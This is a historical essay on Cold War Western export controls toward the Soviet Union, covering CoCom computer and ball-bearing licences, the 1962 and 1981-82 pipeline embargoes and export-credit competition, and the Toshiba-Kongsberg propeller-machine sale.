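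An approval could come with conditions on how the buyer used the goods. In 1975 an American company received a licence for a large computer to run the foundry at the Kama River truck plant. Officials wanted company staff to stay on site for four or five years and report how the Soviets used the machine. The company feared that Moscow would accuse its employees of spying, so the officials agreed that a Soviet representative would write the monthly reports and the company would countersign them. When GAO looked into the case, Commerce could not find the licence to show its final conditions. The monitoring was meant to prevent weapons research on the computer, but the more direct military benefit came from the trucks, which Soviet forces used in the invasion of Afghanistan.

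### The ball-bearing grinders

The Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont made machines that ground the inner surfaces of miniature ball bearings to a very fine finish. These bearings are used in civilian instruments and in the gyroscopes that guide missiles. The Commerce Department revoked licences for a sale of such machines to the Soviet Union in 1961, but approved a similar sale in 1972.

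In early 1972 the interagency committee on export licences unanimously recommended another refusal, even though it knew that several foreign manufacturers offered comparable machines and that a recent attempt to bring those machines under CoCom's controls had failed. Nixon received the recommendation just before his visit to Moscow and did not adopt it. After he returned, the administration reopened the case, arguing that the Soviets could buy equivalents elsewhere.

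Supporters of the sale pointed to Swiss, Italian and Japanese makers as alternative suppliers, but GAO describes an inspection of only the Swiss alternative. A Commerce technician visited a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold both miniature bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. The technician watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and concluded without reservation that they were comparable. The exporting company and the machine tool industry's association agreed. Defense withdrew its objection, the committee reversed itself with little discussion, and Commerce issued the licences four months after the vote to refuse them.

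The comparison settled whether a Swiss machine could do the job, but not how many the Swiss could deliver or how soon. Supply may have been limited. The reviewing officials expected the American machines to relieve a shortage of precision bearings in the Soviet military, and that shortage had persisted even though a Swiss firm was reportedly willing to sell. The Soviets may have been waiting for the American model, but Swiss capacity still needed to be checked.

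Defense also never asked whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop. Switzerland cooperated with CoCom informally and rather unpredictably, and generally avoided sales that would cause a serious confrontation with CoCom members. Nixon's policy was also to disregard foreign availability when an export would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware, and the officials themselves thought this one probably would.

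Critics went further and blamed the sale for making Soviet missiles more accurate. Sutton, in *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy*, lists American ball bearings among the Western contributions to Soviet missile guidance. But the Soviet Union did not need American machines to start making such bearings. *Loza. Brief summary of the plant and workers settlement history*, published by the Russian bearing maker OK-Loza, dates the plant to a 1949 decree signed by Stalin, which set it up to supply precision bearings for gyroscopes and rocket control systems.

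GAO's evidence supports the more modest claim that the machines probably gave the Soviet military more good bearings sooner. That could have improved missile accuracy if bearings were limiting it, for example by letting gyroscope makers pick the best from a larger output. But accuracy also depends on gyroscope design and on the computer that corrects the missile's course, and GAO did not trace any of the bearings to a missile. The effect of the 1961 refusal is just as hard to judge. It kept American machines out for eleven years, but the Soviets could make bearings at home and apparently buy Swiss machines, so the real delay was probably much shorter.

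### The TASS computer

In 1978 the American company Sperry Univac was due to sell a $6.8 million computer to TASS, the official Soviet news agency, which wanted it for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*, a press report of the time, quoted an industry insider who said officials feared that such message-switching systems could also serve military command and control. But President Carter cancelled the sale that July mainly in response to the sentencing of Soviet dissidents. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* quoted an American official who doubted that Moscow would free anyone "over a computer that they could buy from the French".

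He was right about the French. Carter reversed the American refusal after nine months, in April 1979, but a French firm eventually won the contract and TASS got its computer. TASS may have started looking for another supplier before the reversal. It is unclear what it paid or how the French system compared with Sperry's.

Carter's motive contributed to the result, because CoCom existed to control strategic goods and its other members had never agreed to withhold computers over human rights. French officials criticised the cancellation even though a French firm profited from it. West German officials were bewildered by the reversal and wanted Washington to stop basing re-export licence decisions on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. West German firms could lose sales under such a policy because many of their products contained American parts.

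Carter had earlier refused the American company Control Data a licence to sell a more powerful computer, the $13 million Cyber 76, for weather research in Moscow. The Pentagon used a related model to interpret satellite data and break codes, and Time magazine called the refusal sound. Few firms outside the United States, if any, could have offered a machine of that class, so a foreign sale was much less likely to undercut this refusal than the TASS decision.

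### No exceptions after Afghanistan

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the members agreed to propose no exceptions for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted. The United States also revoked licences it had granted, including those for the ZIL lasers, although one laser had already left the country.

The Reagan administration wanted tighter embargo lists and, following the Bucy report, more control over know-how. Some allied governments replied that they had no legal power to control know-how. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) described a wholesale change in the allies' attitude as unlikely. In July 1984 the allies accepted a compromise that set stricter limits on large computers, introduced the first controls on software and advanced telephone switching equipment, and allowed many common desktop computers to be sold freely. An American official quoted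 in *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc* admitted that governments could not do much to restrain "items that are being produced in the millions".

CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Each member continued to apply the old controls at its own discretion until the Wassenaar Arrangement took effect in 1996.

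## Soviet pipelines: the embargoes of 1962 and 1981–82 and the competition in cheap credit

The United States tried twice during the Cold War to delay Soviet pipelines that its allies were helping to build. The dispute in 1962 was over steel pipe, and in 1981–82 it was mainly over the turbines that drive gas along the line. CoCom's members had not agreed to embargo either, so Washington worked through NATO the first time and claimed direct authority over European firms the second time. Both times the Soviet Union could buy from other sellers, and by 1981 they were also offering it cheap loans.

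### The pipe embargo of 1962

In December 1959 the Soviet Union agreed with Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary to build the Druzhba ("Friendship") oil pipeline, which would run for more than 5,000 kilometres. The Soviet section needed pipe about a metre wide, and in 1961 Soviet mills still produced none of that size.

The American delegation at NATO proposed a comprehensive embargo on large-diameter pipe in 1961, according to *What's in a pipe?*, a history of the dispute. Britain strongly opposed it and several other members were lukewarm. Members argued over whether oil pipe was a strategic item, and their views depended partly on their position in the oil market. Cheap Soviet oil threatened the American, British and French oil majors. Oil companies complained that the Soviet Union was selling to West Germany at $1.71 a barrel when the world price was $2.56. The Spectator's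 *Steel Embargo* (1963) reported that people were openly calling this commercial threat the real reason for the embargo. The threat cannot have decided every member's position, since Britain opposed the embargo even though its own oil companies stood to gain.

In October 1962 three West German steel companies signed contracts to sell the Soviet Union 163,000 tons of pipe. The contracts were worth $28 million, according to a newspaper article in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline*, a 1982 collection of press reports. A month later the NATO Council, meeting in secret, recommended that members stop such sales.

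The recommendation had no legal force. Most governments only told their steelmakers what the Americans wanted, but West Germany issued a formal order against the exports. Its parliament had three months to challenge the order. The Social Democrats did so, and the Free Democrats, a coalition party with backers in industry, announced that they would vote against their own government. President Kennedy wrote to Chancellor Adenauer, and an American diplomat in Bonn contacted the Free Democrats' leader. At the last moment Adenauer's Christian Democrats walked out of the chamber, leaving it five members short of a quorum, so the order stood.

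Other countries kept selling pipe. Britain said the recommendation did not bind it, and Italy said it did not cover contracts already signed. Japan and Sweden, which were not in NATO, also kept supplying it. The three German companies cut back their operations, and the Soviet Union sued them.

West Germany complained to Britain several times. In the Commons debate (Hansard, 1963), one MP said the German foreign minister had twice publicly called Edward Heath, the minister responsible, a liar for denying that the NATO decision bound Britain. Heath replied that Britain had explained its position before and after NATO discussed the matter, and that West Germany had stopped its exports "by their own action".

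The American government worried about what would happen if Britain sold the pipe after West Germany had given up its own sale. *Memorandum by the Ambassador at Large (Thompson)* called the wisdom of the original embargo decision debatable but said that abandoning it would damage NATO. Washington probably could not put the same pressure on the Germans, Italians and Japanese a second time.

Llewellyn Thompson, who had recently been ambassador in Moscow, also made a military case for the embargo. He thought transport was probably the weakest part of the Soviet military system. A pipeline to Central Europe would simplify the army's fuel supply and free railway wagons for other traffic. Oil exports would also earn foreign currency, which the Soviet Union could spend on imports with military uses.

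Thompson had no doubt that the Soviet Union could make the pipe itself, but he expected that doing so would slow the pipeline and disrupt an economy whose planners had already committed more resources than they had. By his account, the British replied that the embargo would lead the Soviet Union to develop an industry it would otherwise lack. Thompson accepted this "to some extent", but pointed out that the new industry would take resources from something else.

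The British also argued that a richer Soviet Union would be a safer one. Thompson partly agreed, but thought it depended on timing. He believed the Soviet Union had been changing for the better since Stalin's death, and wanted that change to go much further before the country could afford large programmes to spread communism. He rejected the argument that trade would build friendship, because a few central offices in Moscow handled the trade and kept foreign exporters away from the people who used their goods.

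The two governments therefore agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what a delay was worth. The delay was fairly short. According to NATO's *The Druzhba or "Friendship Pipeline"*, a later note by the French delegation, the line was due to open in 1963, but the embargo delayed its full opening until September 1964. That was nine to twenty-one months late, depending on when in 1963 it was due. Parts of the line had been carrying oil since February 1962. The note does not consider other causes, although Soviet pipelines were often finished late without an embargo.

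Thompson was right about the railways. The NATO note estimates that the Soviet section alone did the work of 60,000 tank wagons and 5,000 locomotives. The embargo kept some of those wagons and locomotives in use for about another year, which would have mattered much more if there had been a war.

The British prediction also came true. By 1965 Soviet mills were producing 600,000 tons of the large pipe a year, more than three times the entire cancelled German order. The pipe was somewhat worse than Western pipe, and the mills made it at the expense of other industrial goods, as Thompson had expected. But by the late 1970s the Soviet Union again depended on foreign pipe. Its biggest gas lines used pipe 56 inches wide, and it imported almost all of that from West Germany, Italy and Japan.

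### How a cheap loan works as a discount

Firms competing for a large foreign order often compete on credit as well as price. An export credit is a loan or guarantee, usually backed by the seller's government, that lets the buyer pay over several years. If the interest rate is below the buyer's market rate, the buyer gets a discount even though the contract price stays the same.

Suppose the Soviet Union borrows $100 million to buy turbines and repays the loan in eight equal yearly instalments, plus interest on whatever it still owes. At a market rate of 16%, it pays $72 million in interest. At 7.8%, the rate on the main German and French loans for the gas pipeline, it pays $35.1 million. The $36.9 million saving is spread over eight years, so it is worth about $23 million on the day of the sale (discounting at 16%), which reduces the effective price of the turbines to about $77 million.

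The seller can recover part of this by charging more for the turbines. The table shows what happens if the buyer still borrows the full price at 7.8%.

| Price charged for turbines worth $100 million | Discount left to the buyer | Interest rate the buyer effectively pays |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $23.4 million | 7.8% |
| $106.5 million | $18.4 million | 9.6% |
| $115 million | $11.9 million | 11.9% |
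| $130.6 million | none | 16% |

The exporter can pass the extra money to the bank to make up for the low interest, or keep it while the taxpayer covers the bank's loss.

Higher equipment prices also seem to have offset some of the cheap credit for the gas pipeline. CIA's *Economics of the Siberia-to-Europe Gas Pipeline* (1981) assumed that Western suppliers would raise their prices by 15%. Hardt and Gold's *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that the Soviet Union was paying an above-market price for German compressors, which raised the effective rate on the loan from 7.8% to about 9.6%. On the repayment terms in the example, that increase corresponds to a markup of about 6.5%, well below the CIA's assumption. Soviet negotiators apparently wanted a low published rate for appearances, and were willing to pay a higher one if the Germans hid it in the price of the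 compressors.

The example probably exaggerates the German concession. The loan was in marks, which carried lower interest rates than dollars, so the 16% market rate used for comparison is too high. Still, Hardt and Gold note that even 9.6% was below the London interbank rate. A Time article reprinted by the Congressional Research Service put the loans from West Germany, France, Italy and Britain at $5 billion, at just under 8% interest when commercial rates were about 15%. On the terms in the example, the discount on those loans would be roughly $1 billion before any markup.

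When one government offers cheap credit, the others are under pressure to match it. If they all do, each may win about as many orders as before, and the buyer benefits most. This resembles the supplier game described earlier, except that governments are now paying to make the sale. The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tried to limit the competition by agreeing on minimum interest rates for official export credits, which took effect in 1978.

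The arrangement was a gentlemen's agreement that set a minimum interest rate but no minimum price. A government that kept to it could lose business. *The Soviet Gas Campaign* (Gustafson 1983), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found that Japan's Export-Import Bank had insisted on the OECD rate, which had apparently held back Japanese sales of steel pipe. The additional orders went to West Germany, whose manufacturers may have offered better credit terms. In January 1982 most members of the European Community agreed in principle to seek a higher minimum rate for the Soviet Union, but this needed the OECD's consent.

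The United States had largely left this competition by then. In 1972–73 the Nixon administration proposed American credits and contracts to develop Soviet gas, including the Urengoi field in western Siberia that later supplied the pipeline to Europe. But the Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 denied government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. A separate law, in force from January 1975, capped new Export-Import Bank lending to the Soviet Union at $300 million unless Congress approved more. Of that, no more than $40 million could go to exploration for oil, gas or coal, and none to production.

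These limits on credit were unilateral, and they may have cost American exporters more than the controls on goods did. OTA judged that the lack of official credit was the main obstacle to American trade with the Soviet Union, because the Soviets were short of foreign currency to pay for imports. European and Japanese lenders supplied the credit instead. The limits probably also weakened Washington's position in 1981, because American firms had fewer contracts at Urengoi for it to cancel.

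### The gas pipeline and the first American ban

The new line was to carry 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year about 4,500 kilometres from Urengoi to the Czechoslovak border, and existing networks would then carry it to Western Europe. West European governments wanted the line because it would reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil and bring large orders to steel and machinery firms when unemployment in Europe was close to 10%.

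The Reagan administration objected that the pipeline would make Western Europe vulnerable to a Soviet threat to cut off the gas, and that the sales would pay for Soviet purchases of Western technology. Its public case relied on much higher estimates of the income than the CIA's. Reagan spoke of $10 billion to $20 billion, and the Defense Intelligence Agency expected up to $11.1 billion a year by the mid-1980s. The CIA estimated $4.2 billion a year in 1980 prices from one line, and $6.7 billion if the Soviet Union built two. Gustafson, writing when European demand for gas had weakened, thought the income might be $3.5 billion by the late 1980s.

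Even on the lower figures, the pipeline mattered to the Soviet Union. The CIA found that the line would barely make a profit by Western accounting standards. But Soviet oil exports to the West were about to dwindle, and the agency saw no cheaper way to earn that much foreign currency. It calculated that the line's income would repay the $8 billion cost of Western equipment and services within two or three years of opening.

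Most of the equipment came from Europe and Japan. The United States did not make steel pipe of the required size, but it did make pipelayers (tracked machines that lower pipe into a trench) and the rotors (rotating parts) for the 25-megawatt turbines that drive the compressors. Three European firms were building those turbines under licence from the American company General Electric, but relied on it for the rotors. The table lists some of the main orders.

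| Firm | Order | American connection |
|---|---|---|
| AEG-Kanis, West Germany | 47 turbines | General Electric licence and rotors |
| Nuovo Pignone, Italy | 59 turbines | General Electric licence and rotors |
| John Brown, Britain | 21 turbines | General Electric licence and rotors |
| Dresser France | 21 compressors | Owned by Dresser Industries of Dallas |
| Komatsu, Japan | 900 pipelayers | None reported |

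On 13 December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law. Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and, at the end of the month, stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the country. General Electric could not ship $175 million worth of rotors and other parts to its European customers. Caterpillar lost an $80 million sale of 200 pipelayers. It had received a licence for the sale only weeks earlier, on the condition that the Soviet Union not use the machines on the export pipeline.

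The allies had promised not to undermine the American sanctions, but they interpreted the promise narrowly. In January the West German economics minister told the cabinet that the promise covered only new contracts in which an American firm was the main contractor. It therefore did not cover the turbines, for which General Electric was a subcontractor. In February Japan's Export-Import Bank announced that Komatsu could complete its sale of pipelayers, which were similar to Caterpillar's.

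### The extension to foreign firms

The first ban had a possible gap because a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, held a General Electric licence to make the rotors and could have supplied the other European firms. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made oil and gas equipment under American licences. A subsidiary now had to refuse Soviet orders even if its product contained no American parts or technology. The extended ban also covered contracts that firms had already signed.

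The new action against the pipeline came less than two weeks after a summit at Versailles, where the United States had pressed its allies to lend less to the Soviet Union. American officials had said at the summit that a European agreement to limit subsidised credit would make further action against the pipeline unnecessary. The allies agreed on a statement about trade with the East, but the United States and France quarrelled in public about what it meant. Washington restricted goods for the pipeline because it had failed to get a firm limit on credit.

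The order rested partly on contracts, because American technology licences had long required foreign companies to follow US rules when they sold the resulting products to other countries. But the European Community called the order unacceptable under international law because it applied American law to companies in Europe. The later foreign direct product rule relies on a similar claim of US authority over products made abroad with American technology.

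European governments then ordered their firms to deliver. Britain used a 1980 law on the protection of trading interests to instruct four companies, including John Brown, to honour their contracts. Italy declared that its firms would do the same. France went furthest. After Dresser France's American parent told it to stop work, the French government requisitioned the company's services under a 1959 law. Dresser France now had to break either American or French law, and on 26 August it sent three compressors to the Soviet Union.

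The United States immediately barred Dresser France and the nationalised French company Creusot-Loire from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Within days four senior officials, including the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, advised Reagan to soften the ban. The penalties on Dresser France and on the British, Italian and German firms that shipped equipment later covered only American oil and gas equipment and technology. Most of these firms probably lost less from the penalties than they would have from breaking the Soviet contract. Dresser's finance chief said that the penalty would not affect the pipeline order. AEG-Kanis had $265 million at stake, and its parent company had just filed for receivership.

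Despite the governments' orders, the firms still lacked rotors. John Brown's first shipment contained six of its 21 turbines, and AEG-Kanis's contained two of its 47. Gustafson explains that European firms could complete only the few units for which General Electric had sent parts before the December ban. Alsthom's factory was small and already had three years of orders. In his view, the June extension therefore added little to the December ban's technical effect, although it caused most of the damage to the alliance.

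The American position was also hard to defend in Europe because the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. President Carter had restricted those sales after the invasion of Afghanistan. According to OTA, the American share of Soviet wheat and coarse grain imports fell from 74% in 1978–79 to 24% in 1980–81, as other exporters made up much of the shortfall. Reagan lifted the restrictions in April 1981 and later offered to sell more. Time put American grain sales at $3.2 billion in the year before the pipeline dispute. The administration argued that grain used up Soviet foreign currency while pipeline equipment helped to earn it. The difference was real, but the Europeans could see that Washington was asking them to give up their best exports while it promoted its own. This fits well with Lisa Martin's finding about visible costs.

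Reagan withdrew the sanctions on 13 November 1982, while martial law was still in force in Poland. In return, the allies agreed to joint studies of trade with the Soviet Union. OTA found that even informed observers in the United States disagreed about what the studies would cover and whether they had started. The allies had made no firm promise to reduce credit or refuse future orders.

### Delay and the Soviet turbine programme

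American officials predicted in June that the wider ban would delay the pipeline by one to three years, but the economist Ed Hewett told a Senate subcommittee in July that a significant delay was unlikely. The Soviet Union could combine the turbines it could still get from Europe with its own new 25-megawatt model and older 10-megawatt ones, although this meant redesigning some compressor stations. More than half the pipe was in the ground by early 1983, and gas from the pipeline reached Western Europe in 1984, the year Soviet planners had aimed for.

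This episode is an imperfect test of whether the Soviet Union could have managed without American rotors, because the ban on General Electric lasted less than eleven months and the European firms could then finish their turbines. A longer ban would have done more harm, but probably to pipelines other than the export line. The Soviet Union was building six large pipelines from Urengoi, and the other five were for domestic use. Gustafson concludes that planners would have moved Soviet compressors to the export line, so that any shortage fell on the domestic lines.

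Those lines were short of compressors before the embargo. The 1981–85 plan called for 25,000 megawatts of new compressor capacity, compared with about 9,400 in the previous five years. Only about 3,100 megawatts was due to come from the Western machines for the export line. In the previous two plans, the Soviet Union had also overestimated its own factories and later bought from the West to fill the gap. Gustafson thinks it may have been counting on doing so again.

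The Soviet Union responded to the ban with a crash programme to produce its own 25-megawatt turbine. The Nevskii factory in Leningrad had built a prototype by 1977, but serious testing started only in late 1979. The gas ministry and the ministry that built the machine blamed each other for the delay. The machine-building minister complained that the gas ministry was slow to test Soviet compressors because it preferred foreign ones and had too much money to spend on them. The embargo ended the dispute, and about 40 factories and institutes in Leningrad joined the programme under the direct supervision of the city's Communist Party leadership.

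Party pressure did less to solve the technical problems. The turbine needed new heat-resistant alloys, blade coatings and welding methods, and the factory had to replace or modernise over 500 pieces of equipment. It completed the first production model in December 1982 after six months' work, compared with four months for the last prototype. Gustafson doubted that the factory would reach the official target of 130 turbines by 1985, and he expected the new machines to break down often. An earlier, smaller Soviet model had averaged 200 hours between failures in its first year and 3,170 hours after five years, whereas Western makers advertised at least 25,000 hours of continuous service.

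The programme also took resources from other projects. One of the factories that joined it was the Soviet Union's leading maker of nuclear reactors, at a time when the nuclear power programme was badly behind schedule. Thompson had predicted this sort of disruption twenty years earlier, and it may have been the main harm the embargo did to the Soviet economy. Nobody knows how great the harm was because, as Gustafson points out, Soviet planners had no systematic way of measuring it.

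Gustafson expected Soviet gas output in 1985 to fall about 50 billion cubic metres short of the target of 630 billion, partly because of a shortage of compressors. But demand was also weaker than planned, so the shortfall might not have hurt much. The pipeline construction minister promised that the country would no longer need to import compressors by the end of 1985. The date was probably unrealistic, but the embargo had made the domestic turbine a priority, which years of complaints between ministries had failed to do.

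### What American firms lost

The most visible replacement sale was of pipelayers. Caterpillar lost its order for 200, while Komatsu had contracts for 900. At Caterpillar's price of about $400,000 each, 900 machines would be worth $360 million. That figure doesn't measure Caterpillar's loss from the ban, because Komatsu's first contract seems to have come before the ban and the Soviet Union might have bought some of the machines from Japan anyway. But the Soviet Union could clearly still get pipelayers, and a Soviet deputy minister claimed in August 1982 that domestic factories were already making substitutes.

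The US government estimated that the oil and gas controls would cost American firms $300 million to $600 million in exports over three years, or $100 million to $200 million a year, when total American exports to the Soviet Union apart from farm products were worth about $700 million. OTA presumed that officials had reached their total by adding up company figures, such as the lists of lost revenue, cancellation charges and layoffs at its subcontractors that Caterpillar gave a Senate subcommittee. If so, the estimate was not independent of the firms that wanted the controls lifted, which had an obvious reason to make their figures large.

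Orders that never arrived because buyers had stopped trusting American suppliers are harder to count. The machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand gave one example in Senate testimony, although it concerned truck engines and the sanctions after the invasion of Afghanistan. The company lost an $8 million contract, which a Fiat subsidiary took over. Insurers then refused to insure its further sales to the Soviet Union and East Germany against political risk, and it gave up deals worth $60 million. This is again a company's own account, but the refusal of insurance is a specific way one cancelled contract could lead to the loss of others.

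### Why West Germany refused the second time

West Germany refused to join the embargo in 1982 because it had much more to lose from this particular deal than in 1962. In July 1982 German banks agreed to lend $1.13 billion to cover 85% of the German equipment for the pipeline, which implies orders of about $1.3 billion. Even allowing for a threefold rise in prices, that is about fifteen times the value of the 1962 pipe contracts. West Germany had also agreed to buy 10.5 billion cubic metres of the gas each year, so by complying it would have given up a future energy supply as well as the sales. Its economy as a whole did not depend much more on Eastern trade than before, as the Soviet bloc took about 4% of its exports in 1962 and about 5% twenty years later.

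Adenauer had been in a weaker position. His country relied on American protection, especially in Berlin, and The Spectator wrote that his new treaty with France had forced him to show loyalty to Washington. Even so, his government nearly lost the vote. Kennedy had asked the West German government to stop its own firms, but in 1982 Reagan gave orders to the firms directly. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt complained that this affected European countries' sovereignty as well as their trade.

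The experience of 1962 also influenced West Germany. Angela Stent, a historian of German–Soviet trade, said at the time that the Germans kept bringing it up, because they had obeyed the embargo and then watched their allies sell the pipe. They had also joined the American boycott of the 1980 Moscow Olympics, which France and Britain did not officially join. Stent did not expect them to give up business again while their competitors went ahead. In July 1982 Schmidt said that West Germany would keep to its contracts "and so will France and Britain", and both countries did.

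## Toshiba and Kongsberg: machine tools for Soviet submarines, 1981–1988

In 1982, while the allies argued over turbines, two companies in CoCom countries were secretly preparing to sell a Leningrad shipyard machines for cutting ship propellers. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the machines and lied to their governments about what the equipment could do.

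### The sale

A fast-turning propeller forms bubbles in the water, and listening devices can pick up their noise at long range. Designers can reduce the noise by giving the blades a carefully twisted shape, which must be cut accurately from a huge metal casting. A numerically controlled milling machine does this by moving along or around several axes at once under computer control. Machines that can combine more axes can cut more complicated curves.

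Toshiba Machine's MBP-110 was two storeys tall, could cut propellers up to 11 metres across, and could coordinate movement on nine axes. CoCom members could freely sell only two-axis controllers to the Soviet bloc, although they often licensed sales of three-axis ones.

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a Norwegian defence study, traces the deal to autumn 1979. The Soviet import agency Tekmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, to find a supplier, and it found Toshiba Machine. Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had drawn the attention of export officials, so the large trading house C. Itoh handled the export instead. The Soviet negotiators asked for Kongsberg's controllers by name and insisted that both Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg supply equipment better than the rules allowed.

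Under contracts signed in 1981, Toshiba Machine sold four MBP-110s for about $17 million and Kongsberg sold their controllers for about $2 million. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, to improve a civilian electricity utility in Leningrad. According to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989), that model did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but no MITI inspector questioned the application. Kongsberg also declared a two-axis version of its controller. Neither Japan's nor Norway's customs service was equipped to check the goods against the paperwork.

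The partners reduced the machines' capability before shipment, and Kongsberg's staff restored it in Leningrad, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reported. Two of the machines were in place by December 1983. In 1984 Toshiba Machine, this time without Kongsberg, shipped four smaller, five-axis machines for another $10.7 million and called them drilling machines.

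### Why the firms broke the rules

Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s. A New York law firm's investigation, described in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, found that the company then watched a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill the order. When the Soviet buyers returned in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

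The parent company, Toshiba Corporation, commissioned that investigation while it was trying to avoid American sanctions, so it had a motive to point to a French firm. But Norwegian records support this part of the account. Between 1974 and 1976 Kongsberg sold 32 programmable controllers to Soviet customers, mostly for Ratier-Forest machines that cut propellers, propeller models and turbine blades. The customers included the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, which later bought the Toshiba machines.

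Toshiba Machine was therefore probably right that a competitor had taken the business, but it is less clear that the competitor had cheated. When a CoCom working group discussed the French sales in 1976, France said it had not submitted them because it did not share the American and British view that the embargo covered the whole package. Wicken suggests that France may have had a point, because the rules then covered numerical controllers but perhaps not computerised ones.

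An American company, Cyril Bath, had a similar experience that year. Washington refused it a licence to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses, then changed its mind because France could supply equivalents. Investigators found that French firms had already exported such presses without asking CoCom. But France never admitted this, so CoCom refused Cyril Bath's request as well.

CoCom kept its discussions secret, so a firm that lost an order could not easily tell whether its rival had received an exception, read a vague rule generously or broken a clear one. In the supplier game described earlier, a seller is more likely to refuse a sale if it expects others to refuse, and an honest disagreement about the rules can lower that expectation as much as cheating does.

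Kongsberg had other reasons to break the rules. The division that made its controllers had rarely made a profit and was close to being shut down. About 30% of its controller sales went to Eastern Europe. Bernard John Green, who led its sales there, said that Kongsberg would not have won the Toshiba order if it had followed the rules. According to Wicken, people in the business generally believed that many firms broke the rules, and Norwegian engineers suspected that the United States used CoCom to protect its own computer makers. The legal risk was also small, because breaking CoCom's rules was not in itself a crime in Norway, although lying on a licence application was.

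### Kongsberg's other sales

In October 1987 the Norwegian police reported that 112 of 141 Kongsberg controllers sold to the Soviet Union since 1974 had been sold in breach of CoCom's rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* described a broad pattern of sales to Soviet defence plants. Besides Toshiba Machine and Ratier-Forest, the police suspected three West German firms (Schiess, Dörries and Donauwerke), Innocenti of Italy and KTM of Britain of re-exporting milling equipment in breach of the rules. They also found that officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents about the sales.

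Wicken's breakdown makes the number of breaches look less alarming. His groups add up to 140 rather than 141.

| Controllers | Sold | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1974–76 | Programmable, for five-axis machines, before CoCom had clarified its rules |
| 29 | After 1977 | Two axes, which the rules allowed |
| 62 | After 1977 | Three or four axes, without the special permission required |
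| 17 | From 1978 to the early 1980s | Programmable, or five or nine axes, clearly beyond the limits |

The figure of 112 is the total minus the 29 two-axis controllers, so it seems to include the 32 early controllers for which the police said Kongsberg could not be blamed. Western governments regularly licensed three-axis controllers, and some Kongsberg employees said they had thought the firm had a general permission. Kongsberg staff said the few four-axis controllers went onto a machine that could use only three axes.

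The last group, the serious one, consists of seventeen controllers. Three were programmable controllers for Atommash, a maker of nuclear power equipment in Volgodonsk. They came with a repair shop that may have allowed the Soviet Union to upgrade simpler controllers itself. Kongsberg had agreed to this order before CoCom clarified its rules in 1976, and probably feared losing the whole contract for 58 controllers if it left anything out. Of the other fourteen, ten went onto five-axis machines from Forest Line, Ratier-Forest's successor, and four onto Toshiba's nine-axis machines. So French machines were still reaching the Soviet Union with illegal controllers in the early 1980s, and this time Kongsberg knew it was deceiving the Norwegian authorities.

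### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

The Pentagon said the Leningrad machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. One official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years to make up for it. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged damage, which is so wide that the figures are of little use as measurements.

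Some of the people who supplied the estimates also stood to benefit from high figures. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer who worked on the affair recalls that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's information to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and anti-submarine technology. The Pentagon may still have been right about the propellers, but its estimates need independent support.

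The main difficulty with crediting Toshiba's machines for quieter Soviet submarines is the timing. Researchers at Norway's defence research establishment said that many small changes had been halving the submarines' noise every three years since the late 1960s. Some American politicians claimed that the machines alone had cut the noise to a twentieth. At the rate the researchers described, a reduction that large would take about thirteen years, so the Soviet navy could have achieved it before 1983 without the machines. In 1985 Norway's chief of defence listed the Oscar class among the quieter new submarines. Wicken dates that class to 1981, two years before the first Toshiba machine arrived.

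American officials made conflicting statements about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. An unnamed government source quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* conceded that French machines had arrived first, but said that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". Some in Washington also told of a noisy Soviet submarine that American boats had followed to its harbour and that was much quieter when it next put to sea. If the story is true, either a new propeller or work on the engines might explain the change. Wicken thinks that machinery was still the loudest part of a nuclear submarine, although he was working from public sources on a highly secret subject.

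Another explanation was the spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer who had sold secrets to Moscow for seventeen years. Well before the Toshiba affair became public, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that intelligence officials suspected Walker's information had shown the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could follow its submarines, and had led it to work harder on making them quieter. This is compatible with the Pentagon's explanation, because Walker's information could have given the Soviet Union the reason to make quieter propellers, while Toshiba's machines could have helped it make them faster.

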